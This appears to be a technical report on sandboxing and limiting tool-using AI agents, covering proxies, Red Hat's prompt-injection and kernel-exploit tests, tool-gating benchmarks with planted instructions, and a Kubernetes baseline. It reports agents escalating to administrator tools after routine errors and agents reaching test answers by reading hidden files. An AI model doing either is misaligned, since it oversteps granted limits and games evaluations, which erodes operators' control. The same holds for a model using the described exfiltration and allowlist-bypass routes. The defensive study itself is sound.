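Anthropic's restricted container has no network of its own, so it cannot look up a domain name or open a direct connection. To download a package, a program sends its request to a port inside the container. A small relay forwards the request through a Unix socket to a proxy outside the container, which looks up the address and records the connection. For cloud deployments, Anthropic recommends placing the agents on a private network without an internet gateway and setting the cloud firewall to block everything except the proxy.

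A proxy can check more than the hostname. In OpenShell, the NVIDIA software that also runs the hardened version of OpenClaw, the proxy checks the destination, the port and the program making the request. Red Hat (2026) reports that it can also check the HTTP method and path, which would let an owner allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads. If a coding agent uses a model on the same cluster, its allowlist may need only the model's address.

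Adding credentials at the proxy is harder, because most traffic is encrypted between the agent's program and the remote service. The proxy sees which host the program asks for and then passes along data it cannot read or change. Anthropic describes three ways around this:

- For calls to the model, the setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` makes Claude Code send unencrypted requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them.
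- For a service such as a Git repository, the owner can offer the agent a tool that passes its commands to a program outside the boundary. That program holds the password and makes the connection.
- For everything else, the proxy can decrypt the traffic, add the credential and encrypt it again. The owner has to install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that programs there will trust it.

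The Git tool is usually the better choice for one or two services, because it also limits what the agent can request. A decrypting proxy covers any number of web services, but the owner must then manage certificates and carefully protect a machine that can read all of the agents' traffic.

Some programs ignore the settings that point them to a proxy. Anthropic's example is the `fetch` function in Node.js, which uses the proxy only if the owner sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` in version 24 or later. In a container without a network, such a program fails. On a machine with a network, it may connect directly and bypass the allowlist, so the firewall has to block direct connections or redirect them to the proxy.

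*Admin Hardening Options* is more permissive. It allows web access in general and blocks SSH, internal networks and the metadata address. Researchers' agents read papers and install packages from many sites, so an allowlist would fail constantly. The guide prefers firewall rules that apply only to the sandbox's group of processes, because they need no separate accounts or proxy settings. Its example starts the sandbox through the per-user service manager, so a machine where that manager is masked needs a different arrangement, such as rules for a separate agent account. The example blocks only IPv4 networks, so an organization that uses IPv6 has to add its own IPv6 ranges.

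The guide accepts the risk of data leaving over the web because the agent already sends its context to the model's provider. This reasoning is weak when the threat is prompt injection, because an attacker who plants instructions in a web page normally can't read the provider's records but can tell the agent to send data to a server the attacker owns, then read it in the logs. Open web access is reasonable for an agent that handles only public data and holds no credentials, but an agent that works with patient records should have an allowlist.

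### What the allowlist cannot stop

Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any host on its allowlist. If the list includes a code-hosting site, for example, a misled agent may be able to publish a private file to an attacker's account there. Checking each request's method and path helps, but a program can also put data in the address of an ordinary download request. Credentials with broad rights make this worse. A key that can only read one repository limits the damage even when the allowlist permits the connection.

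A proxy that does not decrypt traffic also has to rely on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic says code in its sandbox runtime may be able to exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist. It recommends a decrypting proxy to anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

The list can also change while the agent runs. Owners can reload the network rules in NVIDIA's OpenShell at any time, but the process rules are fixed once the sandbox starts. Reloading is convenient when an agent needs one more site, but a baseline should require that every addition is recorded and that the approved list is restored for the next session.

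Some attacks need no network connection, so a network policy can't stop them. In Red Hat's May test, prompts that told the agent to write harmful instructions into the memory or settings files in its own workspace still worked 33% to 50% of the time with every control in place.

### Red Hat's test of two layers

In July 2026 Red Hat tested an outbound policy and a virtual machine, separately and together. It deployed the coding agent OpenCode three times on one OpenShift cluster, with the same container image and the same model, Gemma4-31b. One copy ran in a Kata virtual machine with no outbound policy. Another ran in OpenShell, in an ordinary container, and could contact only the model. The third ran in OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

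The first attack imitated a prompt injection, hidden in a code change, that tells the agent to send its environment variables to an outside party. The tester assumed that a model will sometimes obey, so the test skipped the model and ran the final command directly in each pod. A listener elsewhere on the cluster recorded anything that arrived.

In the second attack, the tester used Copy Fail on an unpatched kernel to try to alter a harmless marker file that containers from the same image share in memory. The tester then started a new container on the same machine and read the file there to see whether the change had spread. Between runs, the tester cleared the host's cached files so that one result could not affect the next.

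| Attack | Virtual machine only | Outbound policy only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending out environment variables | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy Fail | Contained | Reached another container | Contained |

Red Hat labels the Copy Fail result for OpenShell alone "host compromised". The tester changed a file in a neighbouring container, which is slightly narrower than the label but still serious. In Red Hat's earlier test of Copy Fail, the attacker became root in a container without reaching the host. The July result shows that other containers were still at risk. Red Hat also points out that without a virtual machine, OpenShell's proxy shares a kernel with the agent, so a kernel flaw could let an attacker tamper with the proxy.

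Red Hat sells OpenShift and its Kata-based feature, and ships OpenShell as a developer preview in its AI platform. It has published the deployment files and scripts, so others can repeat the test. The test's design is a bigger weakness than Red Hat's commercial interest. Each attack matched the strength of one product and fell outside the scope of the other, so the results were predictable. The test included no attacks on the virtual machine's boundary and none that sent data to a permitted host.

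The test supports having both kinds of control, but it doesn't show that an owner needs these two products. A network policy like the one in Red Hat's May test would probably have stopped the leak from the virtual machine. Either patching the kernel or blocking AF_ALG would have stopped Copy Fail in the ordinary container. Red Hat rejects using seccomp to block AF_ALG because it says this would break encryption libraries, but Linuxfabrik found that standard builds of OpenSSL don't use AF_ALG, and Docker now blocks it by default. The virtual machine's main advantage is that it can protect against the next kernel flaw before anyone knows which feature to block.

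Red Hat published no speed or memory figures for the July test. The closest substitute is its manual for version 1.7 of the Kata feature, *Deploying on bare metal*. By default, Kubernetes reserves an extra 500 MB of memory and half a processor core for each pod that runs in a virtual machine, or roughly 15 GB and 15 cores for thirty agents. These figures are reservations, not measurements of use. The guest kernel and the supporting processes on the host take up about 170 MB when the machine starts, and the agent's own work adds to that.

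The hardware requirement may be a bigger burden than the memory use. According to the manual, nested virtualization is not supported and only physical servers are, which among cloud providers means AWS's bare-metal machines. Red Hat's own tester ran into a similar limit in May and had to use a separate container because the rented IBM Cloud servers could not run Kata.

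## Experiments on giving agents fewer tools

A firewall rule or a seccomp filter applies to an agent's programs no matter which tool started them. An owner can also remove tools, and several research teams measured in 2026 how much that helps. Their results are easy to misread because removing a tool can mean hiding it from the model, making the harness refuse calls to it, or deleting the program behind it.

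### Shown, callable and installed functions

| Kind of function | Where the limit sits | Effect of removing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shown | The tool descriptions that the harness sends to the model | The model has no description of the tool and will rarely try it |
| Callable | The harness's check on each tool call | The harness refuses the call even if the model makes it |
| Installed | The programs in the container or virtual machine | No command can start the program |

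If a harness hides its mail tool from the model but still carries out any call with the right name, the tool can still be used, because injected text can supply the name. Some harnesses also have no setting for turning off certain tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the file-patching tool in OpenAI's Codex could not be disabled in the settings, so the experimenters told the model not to use it.

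Removing an agent's tools for reading files, deleting files and fetching web pages takes away almost none of its abilities if it keeps a tool that runs commands, because an ordinary Linux image includes programs for all three jobs. Freitag gives a small example from Claude Code, where a rule that denies the reading tool access to `.env` files does not stop the agent from displaying them with a shell command. Whether anyone reviews that command first depends on Claude Code's mode. According to Anthropic, manual mode asks the user before running commands, except for a built-in set of read-only ones such as `cat`, while in auto mode a second model reviews actions instead of the user.

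A harness can also inspect the text of each command. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes one that refuses `rm` and `rmdir`, the usual commands for deleting files and folders. Its designers acknowledge that a determined agent can get around the rule, and they rely on a separate sandbox that the kernel enforces.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so protecting a file requires both a sandbox rule and a permission rule for the file-reading tool. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, users cannot override their organisation's deny rules for permissions, but they can widen the sandbox's read access.

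*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do with a command line and no other tools. In one set-up, the researchers encouraged the agents to save scripts for later tasks. The agents wrote their own versions of the missing tools, including a script for a file-storage service that they used in 122 of 348 task runs. During development, agents with a command line also found the test's answers in a public code repository, and read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers stopped this by blocking network access to the repository and encrypting the files, without changing the list of tools.

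### How causal gating chooses the tools to show

Hiding tools still has some value, and a harness can recompute which tools to show at every step. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) proposed doing this with a written contract for each tool, which lists the facts the tool needs and the facts it produces. The harness looks for the shortest chain of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal, and shows the model only the first tool in the chain. For example, to move a dentist's appointment, an agent has to call the calendar's update tool, which needs the event's ID. The harness first shows the search tool, which produces the ID, and then shows the update tool once the search has returned it.

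One experiment tested causal filtering with four models and 100 tools on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. The models completed 83% of tasks when shown all 100 tools and 99% with causal filtering, which also used about 90% less text. Most of the gain came from weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task with all the tools visible.

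Causal filtering treats a tool that reads a file and a tool that deletes one as equally safe to show. In June 2026 the same two researchers added risk to the calculation. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call the result risk-aware causal gating. It works as follows at each step:

1. The harness searches for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the known facts to the goal.
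2. It takes the first tool in that chain that the agent could use now.
3. If the tool carries medium or high risk, the harness hides it until the facts that authorise it are established, for example that someone has confirmed an email's recipient.
4. If it has hidden the tool, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing fact. If no trusted tool can do so, it shows no risky tool and asks for a person's help.

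A chain's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, where the owner chooses λ. A low-risk tool, such as a search, adds 0 to the total risk. A medium-risk tool, such as one that changes a calendar event, adds 1, and a high-risk tool, such as one that sends email or transfers money, adds 4.

Suppose one route to a goal takes a single high-risk step and another takes four low-risk steps, and the route with the lower score wins. With λ at 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and beats the safe route, which scores 4. With λ at 2, the risky route scores 9 and loses. Iyer and Babu set λ to 2 by default.

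The method also restricts where authorising facts may come from. A user's confirmation or a system check can establish one, but text in an email or web page cannot. Otherwise an attacker could write "the recipient is confirmed" in a message and unlock the mail tool.

### What gating achieved

Iyer and Babu's benchmark, RiskGate, adds 80 tasks to the earlier 102. In each new task, a dangerous tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. Some of these tasks, such as replying to a colleague's email, eventually need the dangerous action, while others, such as summarising the email, never do. The researchers also planted instructions in the emails and files that the agent reads, with three wordings for each of the 80 tasks.

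The main test used a scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction if it can see the tool the instruction calls for. This is the worst case for security, because no real model could obey more of them.

| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Planted instructions that worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 100% | 26 | 76.16 | 100% |
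| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| All whose inputs are available | 100% | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Causal filtering | 100% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0 | 0% |

Keyword matching removed about 90% of the visible risky tools but stopped no attacks, so the length of the tool list is a poor measure of safety. At λ = 0.5, gating failed on tasks with a risky shortcut. The harness selected the shortcut, then stopped because nobody had authorised it.

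The perfect completion rates are less impressive than they look because they came from a scripted agent, which doesn't make the mistakes a real model can. In the earlier study, real models given the ten tools that best matched by keyword completed only 72% of tasks.

Iyer and Babu then repeated the 80 new tasks with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. For every model, planted instructions worked 25% of the time under causal filtering and never under gating. The set-up forced the models to call a visible tool wherever their interfaces allowed it. Causal filtering usually shows only one tool, so the models had little chance to refuse. The 25% is the share of tasks that the researchers built with a risky shortcut. The test confirms that the filter works as designed but reveals little about the models.

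When planted text could forge the authorising facts, attacks on gating succeeded 25% of the time, the same as under causal filtering. The method's security therefore depends on who can establish those facts. RiskGate is too permissive because it treats reading a file as establishing that the user has approved deleting it. A real system should require the user's explicit approval.

Gating also relies on the harness refusing calls to any tool it hasn't shown the agent. It helps little when an agent has a command line, because nobody could write a contract listing every fact a shell command might need or produce. Iyer and Babu wrote all the tasks themselves and have not yet tested the method on an independent benchmark.

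### How often agents choose more power than they need

Gating would be unnecessary if models reliably picked the least powerful tool that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models do this, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight domains: business, coding, databases, education, government, healthcare, infrastructure and media.

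Each scenario offers six tools, three with modest permissions and three with more power than the task needs. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as an unreachable server, but a retry succeeds. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns and before trying all three weaker ones.

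Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet at about 3% in the published breakdown. Most models were more likely to take administrator rights or skip a safety check than to widen an action to more users or systems.

Temporary errors raised the rate at which GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool from about 1% to about 10%. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in another 13, and after trying two in another 35. Trying two weaker tools first is a milder fault than going straight to administrator rights, but a simple retry would have worked in all of these cases.

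In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry. Instead, the agent, running on the small model Qwen3-4B, used an administrator's tool that skips the enrolment rules. Web services return errors like this every day, so an agent that responds to them by using a more privileged tool will eventually do so on an important system.

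The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Instructions.** They told the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. This lowered the rates, but less so once tools had started to fail.
- **General safety training.** Training one Qwen model to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a Ministral model they fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.
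- **Training on tool choice.** They rewarded models for finishing with weaker tools and penalised early escalation. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests.

Training on tool choice clearly worked best, but it used the same kind of simulated error as the benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools. Even after this training, Qwen3-8B chose tools more powerful than it needed in more than a quarter of scenarios.

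### Enforcing the limit outside the model

Today's best models are newer than any that Yang and colleagues tested and may well behave better. But if one needlessly used powerful tools a tenth as often as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a company whose agents met a thousand such situations a day would still see this happen about three times a day, even with no attacker involved.

Models also send tools more data than a task needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three older models on 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a user's cancer hospital. The models put unnecessary private details in 81% to 88% of their tool calls, for instance by sending the weather service the hospital's name. When the models were instructed to protect privacy, 36% to 76% of calls still contained such details. Software that rewrote the calls before they left the agent reduced the exposure by 81% to 92%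 on the researchers' own measure.

Instructions work better when they name one forbidden tool and nobody is attacking the agent. In the Codex experiment in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, fewer than 1% of calls used the forbidden patching tool. That figure doesn't count the same edit made in other ways, and a near-zero rate under normal conditions doesn't guarantee that the model will still comply when it reads text written to make it disobey.

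An owner should therefore use instructions to reduce pointless attempts, and rely on the harness and the operating system to enforce the limit. If the harness in the enrolment example had blocked the administrator's tool, the agent would have had to retry or ask for help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the same division, with checks on tool access before execution and explicit authorisation for anything beyond the current task.

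The harness's settings need protection too. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments. An organisation can forbid it by setting `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` to "disable" in its managed settings, which users cannot override. A baseline should include this setting for any machine where the prompts are part of the protection.

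### When nobody can list the needs in advance

One objection to cutting an agent's tools, as to defining "essential" under CM-7, is that nobody can list an open-ended task's needs in advance. When Babu and Iyer guessed at those needs by showing models only the five tools that best matched the request's keywords, success fell from 83% to 61%. Causal filtering avoided this partly because they supplied each task's goal as an exact list of facts, but real requests are vaguer. They suggest adding a few fallback tools when a step fails or the current state is uncertain.

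*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals as well as prevented attacks. By that standard, each of the main replies to the objection has a drawback.

**Task profiles.** Software can read a request and predict which permissions it needs before the agent starts. Noyan trained a small language model to do this, using 500 requests at an invented company, and tested it on 100 more (*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, 2026). Noyan weighted the 15 possible permissions by risk. Limiting agents by department removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and also limiting them to the predicted permissions raised this to 84.4%.

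The prediction also left 21% of the test tasks without a permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a few examples, reduced that to 11% but granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model on the same settings. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and grant permissions with at least 90% precision. No version met both conditions. The 84.4% figure also counts wrongly removed permissions as a gain. *PRISM* (2026), which learns roles from records of past tasks, reports a similar trade-off. It cut the damage an agent could do to 15.9% of what full access allows, with 78.2% of tasks succeeding.

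Predictions like these suit agents whose failed tasks can be handed to a person. An attacker who can influence the request can still obtain extra permissions, but a document that the agent opens after the prediction is made cannot change it.

An agent can start with very little access and ask for more temporarily. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the example of a coding agent on GitHub with an old-style access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools, but the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code.

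In one design, the owner limits which permissions an agent can have, and a service outside the model lends permissions within that limit. Read access lasts up to 60 minutes and write access up to 20. Each loan uses part of an allowance that refills over time, and repeated requests use more of it. The agent can see how much of the allowance each loan would use, and it can return a permission early. In a worked example, an agent repairing a build borrows write access for 6 minutes instead of 20.

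A separate rule forbids any session from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, even if the agent has already returned one of the permissions. In the simulated attack, the attacker uses a public issue to instruct the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs short, but the rule blocks publication. The budget alone would not have prevented the leak in time, since copying a repository takes seconds. The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

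Parkinson and colleagues have not built the system, and they say it is an open question whether models would respond to the prices. The expiring loan is the most practical part, because GitHub already offers tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories.

Any scheme that sends requests to a person runs into approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, but the figure suggests that many people approve out of habit. Claude Code also lets users allow an action "from then on", which turns a temporary need into a standing permission. Temporary access works better if requests are rare and the permission expires automatically.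 Auto mode, now the default on Claude Code's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, relies much less on the user's attention. Anthropic reports that it matched or beat manual review on every measure tested, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that attackers can subvert automated reviewers too.

An owner can replace an agent's general-purpose command line with single-purpose tools. Mak and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this on two benchmarks, one set in a simulated software company and the other covering banking, consulting and corporate law. They also tested a compromise in which the model writes short programs that can call only the single-purpose tools.

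| Tools available | Software company, Opus 4.8 | Software company, GPT-5.5 | Professional analysis, Opus 4.8 | Professional analysis, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tools only | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs limited to narrow tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Command line only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Command line and narrow tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

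Removing the command line lowered agents' scores by 22 to 25 points in the software company but only 5 to 7 in professional analysis. Part of the larger drop may come from the narrow tools that replaced it. The software-company benchmark had none, so the researchers wrote 60, and agents limited to them mostly failed by leaving work incomplete or running into access problems. A better set might recover some of the difference. Adding narrow tools to a command line brought no measurable benefit, so an owner can remove those the command line makes redundant without losing performance.

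Mak and colleagues recommend the command line where the owner can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs limited to narrow tools where policy requires a fixed list. The choice of tools mattered least in corporate law and most in software engineering. An agent that reviews contracts therefore loses little without a command line. A coding agent usually needs one, so its owner has to limit it with the container or virtual machine it runs in and the proxy it connects through.

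## A baseline worked out for an agent with three tools

If an agent never needs a command line, everything it may use can be listed. This example is invented, and its sizes and limits are placeholders. A software company wants an agent that reads a customer's support ticket, searches the product documents and saves a draft reply. An employee checks each draft and sends it.

The company uses Kubernetes. Each tool is a small server program that the harness calls over the network. The ticket system, the document index and the store for drafts run on the same machines, and only the model runs elsewhere.

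### Listing what each tool needs

| Tool | Program | Files | Destination | Credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read ticket | `read-ticket` | Its key | Ticket system | Key that can read tickets but not change them |
| Search documents | `search-docs` | Its key | Document index | Key that can read published product documents |
| Save draft | `save-draft` | Its key | Draft store | Key that can add drafts but not send or delete them |

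Anything not in the table is forbidden, including sending a reply, browsing the web and opening attachments. The harness has its own list: the model's address, the model key and the three tools.

The credentials may be the hardest part to get right. If the ticket system offers only a key that can both read and write, the company has to restrict the `read-ticket` program itself to reading and record in the baseline that the key grants more access than the task requires.

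The company can check the list by logging each program's connections and the files it opens while the agent works through a batch of old tickets. Logging is more dependable here than for a coding agent because each program does one job. If the log shows something that is not on the list, either the list is wrong or the program has a function that should be removed.

### Turning the list into settings

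| Layer | Setting | Reason | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | The harness accepts only three tool names | Planted text can name a tool the model was never shown | A call to `send_reply` returns an error |
| Tools | The harness fills in the ticket number | A ticket could ask for another customer's ticket | A model call that includes another number returns an error |
| Tools | Each key works on one service | A stolen key opens little | The draft tool's key cannot send a draft |
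| Image | One compiled program, no shell or interpreter | No tool runs commands | `kubectl exec` cannot start `sh` |
| Image | Named by digest | A version label can later point to different contents | Kubernetes rejects an image named only by its label |
| Container | Ordinary user, no capabilities, default seccomp filter | A flaw in the program gives an attacker less | On the host, the process's status file shows `CapEff` as zero and `Seccomp` as 2 |
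| Container | Read-only files, 64 MB scratch folder | No tool stores anything locally | A test program can write to `/tmp` and nowhere else |
| Container | No Kubernetes token | No tool manages the cluster | The running pod's description lists no token volume |
| Container | 256 MB of memory, half a processor core | One huge ticket should not slow other work | The kernel kills a test program that uses 300 MB |
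| Network | One destination per tool, no DNS | A flaw in one tool exposes one service | Connections to the other two services fail |
| Network | Tools accept calls only from the harness | Nothing else needs them | A call from another pod fails |
| Network | The harness reaches only the model and the tools | Misled or faulty code has nowhere else to send data | A connection to an outside test server fails |
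| Host | At most 100 processes per pod | A runaway program could exhaust the host | A test program cannot start its 101st process |
| Host | Unused services and kernel modules off, minimum patch level | The containers share the host's kernel | An AF_ALG socket fails, and the kernel version is high enough |

The limit on ticket numbers belongs in the harness because container settings can't distinguish one ticket from another. The tools don't need DNS because the company can put each service's fixed internal address in the tool's settings. The process limit is set on the host because a Kubernetes pod specification has no field for it.

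### Writing the settings for Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of servers called a cluster. Users send it written descriptions of what they want to run, and its API server accepts or rejects each one before any container starts. Each pod belongs to a namespace, a named section of the cluster with its own rules. The specification for the search tool could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
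kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: search-docs
  namespace: support
  labels: {app: search-docs}
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 20001
    seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
  containers:
  - name: server
    image: registry.example/search-docs@sha256:<digest>
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
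      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
    resources:
      limits: {cpu: 500m, memory: 256Mi}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: scratch, mountPath: /tmp}
    - {name: key, mountPath: /etc/key, readOnly: true}
  volumes:
  - name: scratch
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 64Mi}
  - name: key
    secret: {secretName: search-docs-key}
```

The network lines go in a separate object, which applies to every pod with the matching label:

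```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: search-docs, namespace: support}
spec:
  podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: search-docs}}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from: [{podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: harness}}}]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: documents}
    ports: [{port: 9200}]
```

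Kubernetes accepts this policy even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it, so the company has to confirm it with a real connection.

A colleague could still start a pod without any of these settings. To prevent that, the company can have the API server check each pod against Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*, which defines three levels. "Privileged" restricts nothing, "baseline" blocks known ways of gaining privileges, and "restricted" follows current hardening practice but is compatible with fewer workloads.

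Under the restricted standard, a container must run as an ordinary user, have an explicit seccomp profile, and be unable to gain privileges. It must drop all capabilities and may add back only the one for opening low-numbered ports. The standard also bans privileged mode, sharing the host's network or process list, and mounting the host's folders. Together these rules block every launch setting that would undo a container's other restrictions, including a mounted `docker.sock`.

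An administrator turns the standard on by adding the label `pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted` to the namespace, as EKS Workshop's *Restricted PSS Profile* demonstrates. Two similar labels let non-conforming pods start but report them. Avisi Cloud's *Pod Security Standards* explains that "audit" records violations in the cluster's log and "warn" shows them to the user. It makes sense to use both labels for a week or so before enforcing the standard. Anyone who can edit the namespace can remove the label, so the company should also limit who can edit it.

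A pod can meet the restricted standard and still have writable system files, no memory limit, a Kubernetes token and an open network. The company can enforce most of the remaining lines with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a set of short expressions that the API server evaluates on each request. Three of them might be:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: "object.spec.?automountServiceAccountToken.orValue(true) == false"
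  message: "tool pods may not carry a Kubernetes token"
- expression: "object.spec.containers.all(c, c.image.contains('@sha256:'))"
  message: "name images by digest"
- expression: "object.spec.containers.all(c, c.?securityContext.?readOnlyRootFilesystem.orValue(false))"
  message: "system files must be read-only"
```

These expressions check only a pod's main containers. A complete rule also has to cover any init containers, which run before the main ones. It should set `failurePolicy: Fail` so that the API server rejects a request if it cannot evaluate the rule.

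Another option is to correct pods automatically. *Apply PSS Restricted Profile*, an example for the policy tool Kyverno, fills in the fields that the restricted standard needs but does not remove forbidden volumes. Automatic correction is convenient for a company with hundreds of older applications. For a new agent, rejection is better because the reviewed file then matches what runs.

### Testing both ways

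An agent that could do nothing would pass every test in the table where the correct result is a refusal. The company therefore also has the agent process 50 old tickets and checks that it produces a usable draft for each. It repeats both sets of tests after any change to the settings.

A failed connection is weak evidence that the network policy blocked it if the service was down. Three tools and three services make nine possible connections, and the company should try all nine in the same run. Three should succeed and six should fail. The tool images contain no shell to test from, so the tester can start a pod with a testing image and the same label as the tool, which puts it under the same network policy.

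The rules that reject pods need tests of their own. *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, includes a test suite that is a good model. The suite submits one conforming pod description, which the API server must accept, and 17 that each break a rule, which it must reject. It takes about seven seconds and doesn't need a full cluster, so a company could run it on every change. But it tests only what the API server accepts, so it would not detect a network policy that the cluster does not enforce.

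Podala Narasimha also proposes switching off the upper layers to test whether a lower one still prevents the harm. In the example, the tester would bypass the harness and ask the ticket tool directly for another customer's ticket. The request would succeed because the tool's key can read every ticket. Only the harness blocks such requests, so a flaw in it would expose all the tickets. A better design would have the ticket system issue a short-lived key for one ticket when it starts the agent.

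### One shared environment or one per tool

With separate pods, each tool can reach only the destination it needs, which allows three tool-destination pairs. The company could save effort by putting all three tools in one pod, but the pod's network policy would then have to allow all three destinations. Every tool could reach every service, making nine pairs. If each of *n* tools needs its own destination, a shared pod allows *n*² pairs instead of *n*, so ten tools would have 100 pairs instead of 10.

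The extra pairs matter only if a program has a flaw. While the programs behave correctly, the model can only call the tools and cannot make `read-ticket` contact the draft store. `read-ticket` processes text from strangers, so it is the most likely of the three to be attacked. In a shared pod, an attacker who took it over could also use the other two tools' keys. If `read-ticket` ran in its own pod, the attacker would have one key and could reach one service.

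Agents often lack this kind of separation. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles input. An attacker who compromises that code may also be able to change the rules.

Separate pods don't keep the tools' data apart, though, because it all goes into the model's message list. A dishonest customer could use a ticket to plant a false claim or a harmful link in the reply, and the staff member who reads the draft would have to catch it.

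Three pods also require patching three images and maintaining three network policies, but the programs are small and can run permanently. For the support agent, separation is worth the work mainly because one of the tools reads text written by strangers. If all three read only the company's own documents, a shared pod would be reasonable.

### Adding a tool that runs code

Suppose customers start attaching long log files, and the company wants the agent to write short Python scripts to find the errors in them. The company can then no longer list everything the agent needs, and several lines of the baseline stop working.

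| Line that breaks | Why | Line for the code tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shell or interpreter | Running Python is the tool's purpose | Python and a fixed set of libraries |
| A key in the container | A script can read any file the tool can | No credentials |
| One network destination | A script could send it anything | No network |
| An ordinary container | A script can make almost any system call | gVisor or a virtual machine |
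| Runs permanently | A script can leave altered files for the next ticket | One environment per ticket, then deletion |
| 256 MB of memory | Large logs need more | 1 GB and a time limit |

The other container requirements still apply, including an ordinary user account, read-only system files and no Kubernetes token. The harness copies the log and the script into the environment and reads back the output. If the code tool shared a pod with the other three, any script it ran could use their keys and contact all three services.

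METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a similar split in Hawk, its system for running evaluations. A trusted program outside the sandbox makes all calls to the model. The sandbox where the agent runs commands has no model key, and its outbound connections are off by default. Hawk also rejects any evaluation whose settings contain a model key, so a user can't pass one in by mistake.

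Kubernetes normally expects to run many identical copies of a program, which suits a web server better than an agent's workspace. Google announced the Agent Sandbox project for this purpose in Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025). The project belongs to the group of Kubernetes developers responsible for running applications. According to Agent Sandbox's *Overview*, it adds four kinds of object to a cluster:

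- A Sandbox is a single pod with a stable name and, if needed, storage that survives restarts.
- A SandboxTemplate holds settings that many sandboxes share.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a supply of sandboxes already running.
- A SandboxClaim takes one from the pool.

Kubernetes (2026) estimates that starting a new pod adds about a second, which a warm pool avoids. The support agent hardly needs the pool, because its drafts wait for a person anyway. The project is designed mainly for long-lived agents, which sleep between tasks and resume where they left off. The support agent doesn't need to do this, so the company should leave out persistent storage and schedule each sandbox to be deleted when its ticket is finished.

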